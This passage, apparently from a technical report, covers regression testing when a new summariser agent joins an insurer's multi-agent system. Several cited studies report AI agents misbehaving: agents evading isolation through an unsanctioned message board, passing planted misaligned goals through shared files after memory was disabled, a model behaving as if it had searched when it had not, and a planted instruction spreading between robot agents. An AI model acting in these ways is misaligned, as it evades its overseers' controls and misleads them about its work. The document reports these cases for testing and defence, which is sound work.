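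Predicting which cases will flip and testing only those would reduce the number of tests. Sheng and Lu tried this on six benchmarks and six pairs of model versions, using signals such as the model's confidence and the distance between the old and new models' predictions. The best signal depended on the task and the update, and combining signals rarely beat the best single one. Their cross-version signals also require access to a model's internal numbers and a change in the model itself, but the insurer's fraud check runs on the same model as before.

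### Looking inside the average

A real change is easier to recognise when the flips have a feature in common. Suppose the test set has only 60 repair reports longer than ten pages, but 18 of the insurer's 30 flips involve them.

| Claims | Right without the summariser | Right with it | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long repair reports (60) | 56 (93.3%) | 40 (66.7%) | 18 | 2 |
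| All others (940) | 874 (93.0%) | 892 (94.9%) | 12 | 30 |
| Total (1,000) | 930 (93.0%) | 932 (93.2%) | 30 | 32 |

Even with equal chances, noise would cause about four flips among the 60 claims with long reports. The summariser seems to have made the fraud check a little better on most claims but much worse on those with long reports, perhaps because its summaries of long reports leave out the dates.

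Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, argued for testing groups of cases, which they called slices. They proposed that a regression test should fail when a slice's score changes by more than a set threshold. Single cases flip between passing and failing too often to serve as tests, and an average over the whole set doesn't show a developer where to look.

They asked five OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 family to label online comments and discussions as toxic or not, using four different prompts. Treating each pair of models as a possible update, they found that 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. Updates that raised overall accuracy still broke at least one correct prediction 87.9% of the time. In the smaller of the two datasets, 90% of the regressions were on toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of the data. The update from text-davinci-002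 to text-davinci-003 lowered accuracy on that dataset by an average of 16.8% and raised it on the other by 11.8%.

Those models are obsolete, and the finer slices were tiny because the dataset contained only 74 toxic discussions. The percentages are now only of historical interest, but the argument doesn't depend on them. Noise is unlikely to explain most of the flips, because 63.8% of the regressions were on texts that the model labelled the same way in all 20 repeated trials.

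Ma and colleagues used labels that other researchers had already attached to the discussions. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) built a method that finds slices without such labels and then estimates which ones a change has damaged. They tested it on a software-repair agent, using the same 500 tasks as Bjarnason and colleagues.

The method first runs the old version on every task and turns each log into ten numbers, such as the share of steps spent on testing and how consistently the agent worked on the same files. A search algorithm then tries many ways to divide the tasks into slices. It favours divisions in which tasks within a slice have similar numbers, the slices differ from one another, and the old version passes nearly every task or fails nearly every task in each slice. The chosen slices held 5 to 19 tasks.

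After a change, the method runs one to four tasks from each slice on the new version. Classifiers trained on earlier changes with known results then label each slice as regressed, improved or unchanged, based on the difference in failure rate and the fraction of the slice sampled. Slices labelled as regressed go to the top of the list, ordered by how far the agent's logged behaviour has moved towards or away from the pattern of a failure.

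| Change to the repair agent | Tasks solved, before and after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4%, 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4%, 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| New prompt format for issuing commands | 37.8%, 62.4% | 12 of 60 |
| New instructions for submitting work | 56.4%, 50.6% | 28 of 52 |

In the first three rows, the average improved while some slices got worse, as Ma and colleagues would have predicted. Some of that worsening may be noise. Muse and colleagues counted a slice as regressed if its failure rate rose at all, so one extra failure among five tasks was enough. They also built the slices around the old version's results, so a slice in which the old version happened to pass every task could get worse but not better. They don't describe running the unchanged agent a second time, which would have shown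 how many slices get worse by chance.

The ranking beat a random order in every comparison. Its score for finding regressed slices early was 37–46% higher with four tasks per slice and 8–34% higher with one. But running four tasks from each of 52 slices takes 208 runs, over 40% of the full set, and Muse and colleagues scored the ranking on samples they had built so that half the slices had regressed. The insurer would also need new signals for claims work and a history of earlier changes to train on, and it has no such history for newcomers. For now its staff would do better to write down the groups that matter to them, such as injury claims, long reports and repeat claimants. They should do this before the test, because anyone who searches enough groups afterwards will find one that got worse by chance.

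### Written contracts, and right answers that cost more

A behavioural contract is a written set of conditions on what an agent must and must not do, which a program can check against the record of the agent's steps. It requires neither a past result for comparison, which all the definitions so far need, nor a correct answer, which most of them need. The insurer might require that the fraud check never clears a claim without opening the repair estimate. If the fraud check starts clearing claims from the summary alone, it breaches the contract even if every decision is right. *AgentAssay* uses contracts in this way and can check them against recorded executions, so the check needs no further model calls.

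Contracts work best for actions that leave a clear record. "Letters must be considerate" is a reasonable condition, but a person or a model has to judge whether a letter meets it, and those judgements vary as well. A contract also sets an absolute standard. If an agent breached a condition in five runs out of 100 before the new agent was added and in five out of 100 afterwards, it has a fault, but there is no evidence that it has regressed.

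Some changes in an agent's behaviour matter even when its answers stay correct. Software engineers call it a performance regression when a program still works correctly but runs more slowly or uses more memory. For an agent, the equivalents include more model calls per case, longer waits, more questions to human staff and a different choice of tools.

Escalation needs its own measure because it can rise without lowering accuracy. Suppose the fraud check used to refer 76 claims in 1,000 to investigators and now refers 90, and the extra 14 are doubtful cases in which a reviewer would accept either decision. Accuracy stays level, but at 45 minutes a claim the investigators have ten and a half more hours of work. How readily an agent acts can also vary widely. *AutoOnboarder* (2026), a system that prepares agents for a form-filling job, repeated the preparation three times, and the resulting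 agents submitted 18, 37 and 2 of the same 39 valid cases. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) addresses a related loss by limiting how many correct answers a model may lose when it gains the option of not answering. The insurer could do the same by counting an unnecessary referral as a negative flip.

A change in which tools an agent uses may be an early warning. If the fraud check stops opening original documents because the summaries are good enough, its decisions may stay right for months, but they now depend on the summariser. *AgentAssay* tries to detect such changes by condensing each execution into a behavioural fingerprint, a short list of numbers describing features such as tool use and output structure. Its developer reports that fingerprints had an 86% chance of detecting changes that pass/fail testing missed entirely. A changed fingerprint is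 a reason to look at the agent, but it doesn't show whether the change is harmful, so the decision to block the release still depends on the tolerances.

### Disputes that measurement does not settle

A new agent can make one existing agent worse while improving the population as a whole. Suppose the summariser raises the number of frauds that the fraud check misses from 20 to 26 in 1,000 claims, while payments to the wrong account fall from 15 to three. The insurer makes fewer mistakes in total, but the head of fraud has a worse agent. The total also counts all mistakes equally, although a missed fraud may cost far more than a payment that the insurer can recover. Someone responsible for both agents can reasonably accept this trade, provided that the decision is explicit and the fraud check's higher miss rate stays on record. But no one should accept a breach of a contract in return for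 improvements elsewhere, because the contract would then no longer be a requirement.

The estate also needs its own tolerance, because it can regress even when every agent stays within its individual limit. If a claim passes through five agents and each one's success rate drops from 99% to 98%, every agent is within a two-point tolerance. But if their errors are independent, the share of claims that get through without a mistake falls from 95.1% to 90.4%.

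People may also disagree about whether a change is a regression because the old behaviour was wrong. Suppose the fraud check has always cleared invoices from one garage because it misread their layout, and with clean summaries it now refers 12 of them. Comparing these results with the old outputs would count 12 regressions, although the referrals are correct under the insurer's policy. The remedy is to mark results against the policy, and to have a person review any apparent regression where the old answer is the only evidence of what is right.

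A harder case is an old fault that did no harm until the new agent arrived. Software testers call this an unmasked regression. One example is the routine letters that mention a discrepancy to honest customers. Although the summariser's team can fairly say that the fault is in the letters agent, which has always repeated whatever it finds in the claim record, those letters would start going out on the day the summariser is released. They therefore count as a regression in the insurer's release decision, whichever team has to fix the fault.

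Resetting the baseline after every release can hide a gradual decline. Suppose the tolerance is two points and each of six successive new agents lowers the fraud check's score by 1.5 points. If the insurer resets the baseline each time, all six pass, even though the score falls from 93% to 84%. Against the original baseline, the second agent would have failed because the total loss had reached three points.

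Keeping only the original baseline also has drawbacks, because it becomes outdated as policies and claims change and doesn't reflect later improvements. An agent that rises from 93% to 97% and then drops to 93.5% still passes against the original. The insurer should therefore keep two baselines, the most recent approved release and an older fixed one, and require each new agent to pass against both. Someone with authority can replace the fixed baseline, but should give a written reason beyond the agent no longer meeting it.

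### One page for each incumbent

A workable definition of a regression is a shift that breaks a stated requirement or exceeds a tolerance that the owner agreed before the test. Each incumbent therefore needs a page that states its requirements and tolerances. The page for the fraud check might read as follows, with illustrative figures.

| Heading | Fraud check agent |
|---|---|
| Must never change | Opens the repair estimate before clearing a claim. Refers every claim that carries a police warning. Never contacts the claimant. |
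| May move, within limits | Correct decisions: down by at most 2 points overall and 5 points in any listed group (injury, long repair reports, repeat claimants). Unnecessary referrals: up by at most 5 per 1,000 claims. Model cost per claim: up by at most 20%. Typical time per claim: up by at most one minute. |
| Free to change | Wording of internal notes, order of reading, number of extra searches. |
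| Who decides | The head of fraud sets the limits and judges disputed cases. The head of claims may accept a loss beyond a limit in return for a gain elsewhere, in writing. The summariser's team decides neither. |
| Baselines kept | Repeated runs of the last approved release and of the fixed baseline on the same claims, with the prompts, model versions and records that produced them. |

The first two rows match two kinds of limit in the research on model updates. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, earlier work required a negative flip rate of either zero or at most a given constant. Zero is not a usable limit for an agent's decisions, since an unchanged agent would often fail it. It is better to reserve "never" for actions that a program can check and ideally block, and to set a nonzero limit for everything that depends on judgement.

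How much of the page belongs in each row differs from agent to agent. Most of the payments agent's page would go in the first row, because the payee, the amount and the £5,000 limit leave little room for acceptable variation. The letters agent could have almost complete freedom of wording, subject to a few fixed conditions, such as quoting the excess from the policy itself and never mentioning a suspicion of fraud. Its owner might not have thought to write down that last condition before the summariser was introduced, so owners should reread their pages whenever a new agent adds something to what their agents read.

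## Mapping which agents can be affected, and limiting the effect by design

Checking every incumbent's page in full for each newcomer would be slow and expensive. Change impact analysis, which software engineers use to predict the likely consequences of a change before making it, helps the insurer decide where to check most closely. For agents, this mostly means finding out what each agent can read from the others.

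### Drawing the map

The engineers start with an inventory that lists each agent's owner, tools, permissions and data stores. *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends keeping a lasting record of this kind and warns against leaving it without updates once an agent is live. AWS calls this record an agent registry, but it is separate from the registry that the insurer's agents load. The inventory should also include ordinary programs that copy data between stores, since an agent's output can travel through them.

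Next, the engineers draw an arrow from A to B wherever B can read something that A writes. Messages are easy to map, but much of the influence between agents may pass through shared stores. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies, including insurers and banks, for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, the Gradient Institute's follow-up to its 2025 report. They found that few organisations deliberately connect agents across departments, though agents may still interact through shared documents, calendars or code.

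*AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that recovers some of these dependencies from an agent program's source code. The tool represents shared memory as two arrows, one from the writing agent to the store and one from the store to the reading agent. In a sample of 60 projects, it found 1,222 data-flow links, while two earlier tools, which mainly looked for explicit workflow steps, found none. That count includes links between an agent and its own prompt or tools, so it overstates how much the agents in those projects influence one another.

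The tool covers five programming frameworks and excludes low-code agents, which a department may well have built without telling the engineers. It also analyses one program at a time, so if the insurer's agents are separate programs, someone has to join the graphs by hand. It marks every path the code permits, even if the model would never take it. When choosing what to test, including extra paths is safer than missing real ones.

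The engineers have to use other sources for some of the arrows on the map. They link agents that share a call limit, and they link the new agent to every agent whose list of tools will change when it is added.

They then mark everything they can reach from the newcomer by following arrows. If G is the map and n is the newcomer, the exposed set is

E(n) = {v : G contains a path from n to v}

When agents share a record, this set often includes nearly all of them. The marking is therefore more useful for ruling agents out than for ranking the rest by importance.

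The engineers compare the map with production logs before relying on it. *GRADE* (2026) represents recorded agent runs as graphs, which makes this comparison easier. A link that appears in the logs but not on the map indicates an undocumented reader. A link on the map that never appears in the logs should stay, because the new agent may bring it into use. The logs must cover at least one full business cycle, or they will miss a job that runs once a month. They must also identify the reader. If three agents use one database account, the log shows that something read a record but not which agent did. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running agent a persistent identity and not sharing credentials.

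The last step is to rank the existing agents by exposure and harm. Exposure combines the share of an agent's cases that the new agent can reach with the share of its input on those cases that comes from the new agent. Harm combines the damage one error would do with how hard it would be to reverse. Multiplying exposure by harm gives a rough order, but it can rank an agent too low when its irreversible errors are rare. Agents that can take irreversible actions therefore belong near the top whatever their score.

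An agent's distance from the new agent is a poor reason to rank it as unlikely to be affected. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a planner, an executor and a critic working in sequence. A flawed plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

### The insurer's map

| Incumbent | Paths from the summariser | Claims exposed (illustrative) | Harm of one error | Rank |
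|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud check | Reads the summary, can call the summariser, receives whatever triage sends | All it receives | A fraudulent claim gets through | 1 |
| Payments | Reads the claim record, pays what triage fast-tracks, retrieves stored notes | All, with old summaries in the notes for one claim in five | Money goes to the wrong account | 2 |
| Triage | Reads the summary, can call the summariser | All | A doubtful claim skips the fraud check | 3 |
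| Customer letters | Reads the summary | All | A wrong or hurtful letter | 4 |
| Intake | Shares the model account | Those that arrive at peak times | Delay | 5 |

A diagram of messages between agents would not show the stored notes. Suppose a nightly job, which isn't an agent and sends no messages, copies free text from the day's claim records into the notes on each claimant. When a claimant makes a second claim, the payments agent retrieves notes on the first, including a summary that the summariser wrote months earlier. That summary reaches the payments agent through the claim record, the nightly job and the stored notes.

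The map shows which agents are exposed but not which lines on their pages need rechecking. *DRILS* (2026) automates a similar task for software requirements. Two LLM agents receive the requirements, a graph of the dependencies between requirements, and the proposed change, and each lists the requirements that the change may affect. A third agent compares the two lists and helps settle the final set. The insurer could use a similar method to draft a list of lines to recheck for each owner to correct. Owners may also know about paths that appear in neither code nor logs, such as a clerk pasting summaries into a spreadsheet.

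### What a design control can prove

A test of the payments agent estimates how often something goes wrong on cases like those in the test. If the database blocks that agent from reading the summary field, the block applies to every claim, including kinds that nobody thought to test. A good design control can therefore replace some testing, but it covers only one channel, and someone has to check that it works in the system as built.

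| Control | Channel | Claim it supports | Check | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate memory | Stored notes | Summaries never displace the notes that payments retrieves | Repeat the same retrievals with and without the summariser and compare the notes | Payments loses useful history |
| Read-only access | Shared record | The summariser cannot change a field that other agents read | Attempt a write from its account and confirm the refusal | Summaries need a separate store, and readers need an extra step |
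| Fixed message format | Messages | Every summary has a date for each repair estimate or an explicit blank | Submit faulty summaries and confirm that the validator rejects them | Details without a field disappear |
| Reserved capacity | Shared call limit | The summariser cannot use calls that the incumbents need | Overload the summariser and confirm that the others still get their 450 calls a minute | Summaries arrive late at peak times |
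| Explicit routing | Registry | Triage still takes doubtful medical files to the fraud check | Compare the tool list that triage loads before and after, then check where its calls go | Triage cannot consult the summariser even when that would help |
| Narrow permissions | Shared record | Payments cannot read the summaries | Request the field from the payments account, and plant a false detail in a test summary | Payments misses a warning about changed bank details |

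The planted detail is needed as well as the permission check because an agent can receive information indirectly. For example, the database might correctly refuse the payments agent's request for the summary, while the nightly job copies text from the summary into a note that the agent can retrieve. If the engineers put a green caravan, which appears in no real document, into a test summary, they would find it in that note the next morning. An invented fact works better than a random code because an agent along the way may reword the text and drop the code.

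An agent can also get around a restriction by asking another agent for help. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The payments agent cannot read the summary, but it might ask the letters agent, which can. Reid and colleagues say LLM agents are particularly prone to granting such requests because models are not generally trained to question the authority behind an instruction. They recommend narrowing an agent's authority whenever it passes work on and checking that authority again before each privileged action.

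Reserving capacity can move an effect from one channel to another. Once the engineers reserve 450 of the 600 calls a minute for the incumbents, the summariser gets only 150 of the 250 it needs at peak. The other 100 calls a minute wait, so an hour-long peak leaves a backlog of 6,000 calls. If triage waits for each summary, the summariser still slows it down. If triage doesn't wait, it handles Monday morning's claims without summaries and Tuesday's with them, so the tests need to cover both cases.

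Separating agents' memories sacrifices the most where agents could learn from each other's work, but sharing memories can leak private information. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group's agent that stores one scientist's preferred methods in a shared playbook and later reveals that scientist's unpublished work to a colleague. The agent records whatever improves its performance and cannot tell which information is safe to share. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) describes a compromise that shares reusable experience across users but keeps each user's preferences separate. The insurer could similarly share what its agents learn about document layouts and keep facts about claimants separate.

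*State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) examines summaries that agents reuse later, and argues for controls on when a store is updated as well as on reading and writing. If the insurer added summaries to the stored notes only after a person had closed the claim, fewer mistakes would reach the next claim.

The benefit of separating agents can be narrow, as a small robotics experiment shows. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), researchers planted a malicious instruction in what one agent, Alice, observed. When a single model call chose both agents' actions, the instruction also affected the other agent, Bob, in three of five runs. Separate calls stopped this spread, even though the agents still shared a task list and memory. However, separate calls did not protect Bob from an instruction planted in his own observations.

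### Where design arguments fail

For agents under one organisation, Reid and colleagues recommend fixed formats more strongly than any other control. They cite a study in which roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents. In their example, a chatbot asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney in plain prose, and the booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office. On a form, the departure airport and cabin class would have been visibly blank, and the booking agent would have asked for them.

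Checking an output's format can reveal a missing value, but not a wrong value of the right type. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, had four open models turn 300 restaurant orders into structured data, with and without strict enforcement of the format. With enforcement, every output had a valid format. The strongest model got 81.3% of orders exactly right, against 83.0% without enforcement, a difference that could easily be chance. The weakest got 2% right and wrongly accepted 41.7% of all orders, which it should have stopped, for instance because of an allergy. One model received an order for two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, and put avocado in both.

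The orders were synthetic and the models fairly small, so these rates are weak evidence about a current claims agent. But a format check could not have caught the avocado error with any model, because two bowls with avocado is a valid order. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) cites measurements in which strict formats increased both valid outputs and answers that were valid but wrong, so teams should count the two separately.

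Meaning can also be lost when one agent passes information to another. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of this loss without an attacker. In one, summaries kept the facts but dropped the markers that limited how an agent could use them, and typed data did not reliably do better than free text. In another, the loss of policy facts rose from 0% when a single agent did the work to 85% when an orchestrator divided it among subagents. The insurer's summariser could correctly report a claimant's depression but omit that the doctor disclosed it only for the injury assessment. The letters agent would then have no reason to leave the depression out of its letters.

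Two agents can also read the same field differently. The summariser might fill "incident date" with the day the claimant reported the accident, while the fraud check treats it as the day the accident happened. Reid and colleagues discuss this mainly as a problem between organisations, but note that a division or team can count as an organisation for this purpose.

Undocumented readers weaken any argument that relies on the map. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment called the AI Village, in which agents from several companies were organising an event when one of them invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to find the list, created an empty file with a suitable name in the shared file system. Every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.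 A map that showed only messages would not have explained how the belief spread. Recording who created each file, and on what evidence, would have made the empty one easier to spot.

Agents may also find routes that are missing from the map. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported in August that agents meant to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. If a known route is closed, agents may just use another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which researchers gave agents misaligned goals, which the agents could store in memory for later agents to pursue. When the researchers disabled the memory interface, some agents passed the goals on through shared files instead. The insurer's agents have no such instructions, and an agent that only summarises has less opportunity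 to look for a workaround. Still, removing a channel by design does not establish that no influence remains.

### How much testing follows

AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements* classifies each change by technical scope and business impact. Technical scope is whether the change is to a prompt, a tool, a model or the architecture. Business impact ranges from none, through a minor adjustment and a significant process change, to an effect on compliance. Together they determine which approvals and documentation the change needs and how rigorously to test it. AWS leaves each organisation to fill in the matrix, and the insurer's might look like this.

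| Change to the summariser | No or minor business impact | Significant process change | Affects compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The summariser's own tests | Add the agents that read its output directly | Every exposed agent |
| Tool or model | Add the agents that read its output directly | Every exposed agent | Every exposed agent, plus compliance review |
| New agent or new connection | Every exposed agent | Every exposed agent, for longer | Every exposed agent, for longer, plus compliance review |

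The column headed "no or minor business impact" is the weak point, because the team making a change must predict its impact before anyone has tested it. Adding one sentence to a tool's description can increase the tool's use several-fold, and a team could in good faith classify that addition as a wording change. It is safer to take the impact from the map, using the worst harm among the agents that the changed output can reach. Under that rule, even a new prompt for the summariser would rarely fall in the first column while payments and the fraud check can read the summariser's output.

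The rule could become unworkable if it applied to every small edit. AWS warns that teams bypass a process that is too heavy and create an informal, unrecorded one. Design controls can reduce the testing needed. If the engineers cut both routes by which summaries reach payments, and the planted caravan confirms it, payments can be left out of tests of the summary's wording, but it must stay in tests of which claims triage puts on the fast track.

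A single organisation can apply all these controls itself because it governs every agent. Reid and colleagues present them as options to weigh against cost and risk, and do not measure how much each one reduces failures. They do not accept controls as a substitute for testing the agents together. They recommend running all the agents, configured as they will be in production, in a controlled environment where they can interact over several rounds. Testers should start with few agents and a limited range of actions, then add more of both. They should also inject faults such as delayed replies and corrupted intermediate results.

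They concede that this is hard, because the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, and existing methods rely on simplified simulations that differ widely from deployment. It also isn't always clear where the system ends. A claimant who uses an AI agent to write to the insurer adds an agent that the insurer doesn't govern, and the summariser reads its letters. For the part the insurer does govern, the map lists what the test environment has to contain, including the nightly job.

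## Building a test with and without the new agent

The basic test runs a batch of claims through that environment twice, once with the summariser and once without. If the fraud check does worse with the summariser, the cause may be the summaries, the extra traffic, or chance variation between runs. Separating these explanations takes four arms, or test conditions to compare.

| Arm | What runs | What it isolates |
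|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The five incumbents | Nothing by itself |
| Repeat baseline | The same five again | Against the baseline: normal variation |
| Newcomer | The five and the summariser | Against both baselines: the summariser's whole effect |
| Stand-in | The five and a dummy that makes as many model calls and takes as long as the summariser, but leaves the summary blank | Against both baselines: traffic and delay. Against the newcomer arm: content |

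Suppose the fraud check decides 93.4% of claims correctly in the baseline, 93.0% in the repeat, 91.1% with the stand-in and 90.2% with the summariser (illustrative figures). Accuracy with the summariser is three points below the two baselines' average of 93.2%. Traffic and delay account for 2.1 of those points, so the engineers should look at the call limit before they reword any prompts. The remaining 0.9 might be noise, since two identical arms differed by 0.4, and only more runs could settle it.

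Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019) used a similar design for financial markets in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*. They ran each simulated market twice, once with a trader that placed a single large order and once with the same trader present but not placing the order. A shared random seed gave the 100 background traders the same random numbers both times, so any difference in their behaviour came from the order. An insurer that rents its models can't do this, because hosted models don't reliably give the same output for the same input, so it needs the repeat baseline. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, got exact repeats only from a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed.

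The stand-in always has some effect of its own. A blank summary may prompt an agent to open the original documents, which would partly hide the harm from delay. If the engineers list the stand-in in the registry, triage may call it and get nothing back, but if they leave it out, the "content" comparison also includes the effect of the registry entry.

### What has to match

Every arm of the test should have the same claims, scheduled to arrive in the same order and at the same times. Each arm should also start with the same stored notes, model versions and tool state, including the payments ledger and the system clock. The copy of the stored data should date from the day before the first claim in the batch, because later notes could reveal how a claim ended.

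Tool state is easy to overlook. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use personal apps, compared simulated tools with real ones on 50 recorded interactions. A simulated tool could fail just because it lacked a user who existed in the real system, so *MCP-Persona* inferred the real tool's state from each recording and loaded it into the simulator first.

The arms should run at the same time, because the provider may change something between a Monday run and a Thursday run. They should also use separate provider accounts with equal limits, or the summariser's calls will slow the baseline down too.

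Once the test starts, the engineers should let the arms diverge. For example, the summariser may lead triage to send fewer claims to the fraud check. If the engineers sent the fraud check the same claims in every arm, they would hide one of the effects they are looking for.

They should also compare the baseline with production. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI forecasts a new model's misbehaviour by taking real conversations up to a user's message and having the new model write the next reply. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment and compared the results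 with what it had done in production. Most of the error came from the test environment. With a perfect test environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

The insurer can run last month's claims through its baseline arm and compare the decisions with those its live agents made. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less well validated, but they leave its size to judgement. The comparison with production gives a minimum for this factor. If the fraud check missed 3% of frauds in production and only 2% in the baseline arm, the factor should be at least 1.5.

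### Four ways to run the comparison

| Method | What runs live | What it can reveal | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One incumbent on saved summaries | The fraud check, for example | Its direct response to a summary | Rerouting, delay, anything later | One agent's model calls |
| Replay | The summariser and one or two incumbents | Their responses within a real past claim | Most of what follows once an agent acts differently | Few model calls, after the work of recording |
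| Simulated environment | All six agents, with imitation services and claimants | Chains of reactions and loops | Whatever the imitations leave out | Every agent's model calls, and upkeep of the imitations |
| Full copy | All six agents with duplicates of the databases, nightly job and call limits | Undocumented routes and shared limits as well | How real claimants and banks respond | The highest, since the insurer maintains a second estate |

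The insurer should start with the methods that need few resources, because they are good at finding faults. It should then run more thorough tests, because passing the first ones is only weak evidence that there are no faults.

### Traces and mocks

To test one incumbent, the engineers run the fraud check on the same claim many times, with a saved summary in only half the runs. The summary is a mock, a substitute that returns prepared responses in place of a real part.

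*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, by engineers at BMW and AWS, combines mocks with traces and assertions. A trace records each memory lookup, model call and tool call an agent makes while answering one request. An assertion compares the trace with the expected behaviour and fails the test if they differ. One of the engineers' agents diagnoses faults in cloud systems. It has to look up the system's architecture before reading the error logs, because many services produce similar errors, and the engineers use the trace to check that order. The insurer could use traces in the same way to test the fraud check's rule about opening the repair estimate.

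The engineers sometimes mock the model too, scripting its first few replies to bring a conversation to the point they want to test, then switching to the real model. They arrange their tests as a pyramid, with many quick tests of single components at the bottom, fewer tests of components working together, and the fewest tests of the whole system. A layer runs only if the one below it passes. Their evidence that this saves time is qualitative and comes from a handful of projects. For testing a new agent, the order makes sense but the proportions probably don't, because most of the harm it can do to existing agents shows up only when agents run together.

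They also warn that an integration test in which every part is a mock reveals little about the integration. Red Hat, the software company, made the related point in July 2026 that a test which replaces the model with canned replies checks the code around the agent but none of the agent's decisions. Its example is an agent that passes all such tests and then runs a web search whenever somebody types "Hello". Red Hat recommends sending fixed queries to the live agent, by default eight times each, and checking which tools it calls. The insurer can therefore mock the summariser when testing the fraud check, but not the fraud check's own model.

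### Replaying a recorded claim

Replay takes its mocks from a real run. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool for "cut-point replay".

1. Developers mark the boundaries in an agent's code, which are the points where it calls a model, calls a tool or chooses a route.
2. While the agent works, Chronicle saves the input and output each time the run crosses a boundary, and numbers them. Three calls to a model become agent[1], agent[2] and agent[3].
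3. For a test, the developers choose which crossings to run live with new code. The record supplies the output of all the others.
4. Chronicle matches crossings by name and number. If the new run crosses a recorded boundary more or fewer times than the old one did, the replay stops with an error.
5. An assertion checks what the live part did.

In one of the six recorded failures, an agent turned a request for about $1,000 of stock into an order to sell 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test replays the model's mistaken instruction from the record but runs the order tool live. It fails with the original tool, which sells the shares, and passes with a corrected tool that has a cap to block the sale.

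For all six failures, the tests failed the faulty code and passed both the corrected code and harmless edits to it. A comparison method that took every output from the record failed all three versions because it never ran the tool. Chawla and Koul then made 192 small alterations to the corrected tools, and the cut-point tests caught 51. None of the other 141 let the unsafe action through, because 110 made no difference on the recorded input and 31 changed only details that the assertion ignored.

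This shows that the mechanism works, but gives little evidence of how well it would work on a real population of agents in production. Chawla and Koul wrote the failures, the corrections and the assertions together, and every model in the benchmark was a fixed program rather than an LLM. Each failure had three steps, with no loops, retries or routing between agents. The tool doesn't yet handle parallel tool calls, and the count check can't detect a change in the order of calls if their number stays the same.

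The insurer could record the processing of a claim, then replay it with the summariser and the fraud check running live and the recording supplying everything else. If the fraud check now searches past claims twice instead of once, the recording has no second result and the replay stops. This is evidence that the fraud check's behaviour has changed, though not necessarily for the worse. A single search for a different name would be harder to notice, because the number of searches would still match and the fraud check would apparently receive the old result.

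### Why a recording cannot show reactions

Suppose the fraud check, prompted by a summary, refers a claim that it originally cleared. The recording continues with a payment, a letter and the claimant's thanks, none of which would now happen. Replay is valid only if the change under test would not have altered the recording. *CausalSim* (2022), which deals with simulations built on recorded data such as network traffic, calls this condition the exogenous trace assumption.

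The assumption is close enough to true in some settings. *Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* (2022) accepts replayed market data for a trader whose orders are small, but warns against it for one whose orders make up a large share of the volume. The summariser is like a very large trader because it writes in every claim record.

Balch and colleagues show that replay leaves out how traders react to a new order. When they added a large order to a replayed morning of real trading, the price jumped and then drifted back towards its original path, because the recorded orders kept arriving unchanged. In the simulated market, where traders responded to the price and to their own changed holdings, the price settled at a new level. They couldn't establish which result was more realistic, since nobody can observe the same real market with and without the order, but the lasting change fitted existing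 models better.

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how quickly a recording goes out of date for LLM agents. Gonuguntla stopped software-repair agents 30% or 70% of the way through a task, rebuilt the environment, and let either the same model or a different one carry on. The table gives the average share of the remaining recorded steps that the new run matched before first diverging.

| Who carries on | Stopped at 30% | Stopped at 70% |
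|---|---|---|
| Small model, its own run | 27% | 63% |
| Larger model, taking over from the small one | 3% | 34% |
| Larger model, its own run | 74% | 86% |
| Small model, taking over from the larger one | 8% | 39% |

She also predicted the outcome of each switch from the new model's earlier recorded attempt at the same task. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where she predicted success or the real run succeeded.

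There were only five cases, and the models were small and solved at most 3% of their tasks. Gonuguntla also changed the model itself, which is a bigger change than adding another agent, so an existing agent's recording might stay usable for longer when only a new agent is added. But the small model departed from its own recording on more than 90% of attempts even when nothing had changed, so replay for such an agent fails through ordinary noise, with or without the new agent.

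Her method also shows that recordings can reliably restore the environment. She restarted each run by re-executing the recorded actions up to the stopping point, which rebuilt the environment exactly in 707 of 708 cases. The insurer can use a recording to bring a claim to the point where the summary appears, then run everything live from there.

### Imitating services and claimants

Running everything live requires a safe test environment. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) lists three objections to testing with live production tools: they limit the rate of calls, tests could change real customers' data, and many have no separate test version. The study replaced 281 tools with an LLM that made up a suitable response for each scenario. This is quick to set up, but for payments the insurer would want a mock with its own database, so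 that a payment made on Tuesday is still on record on Wednesday.

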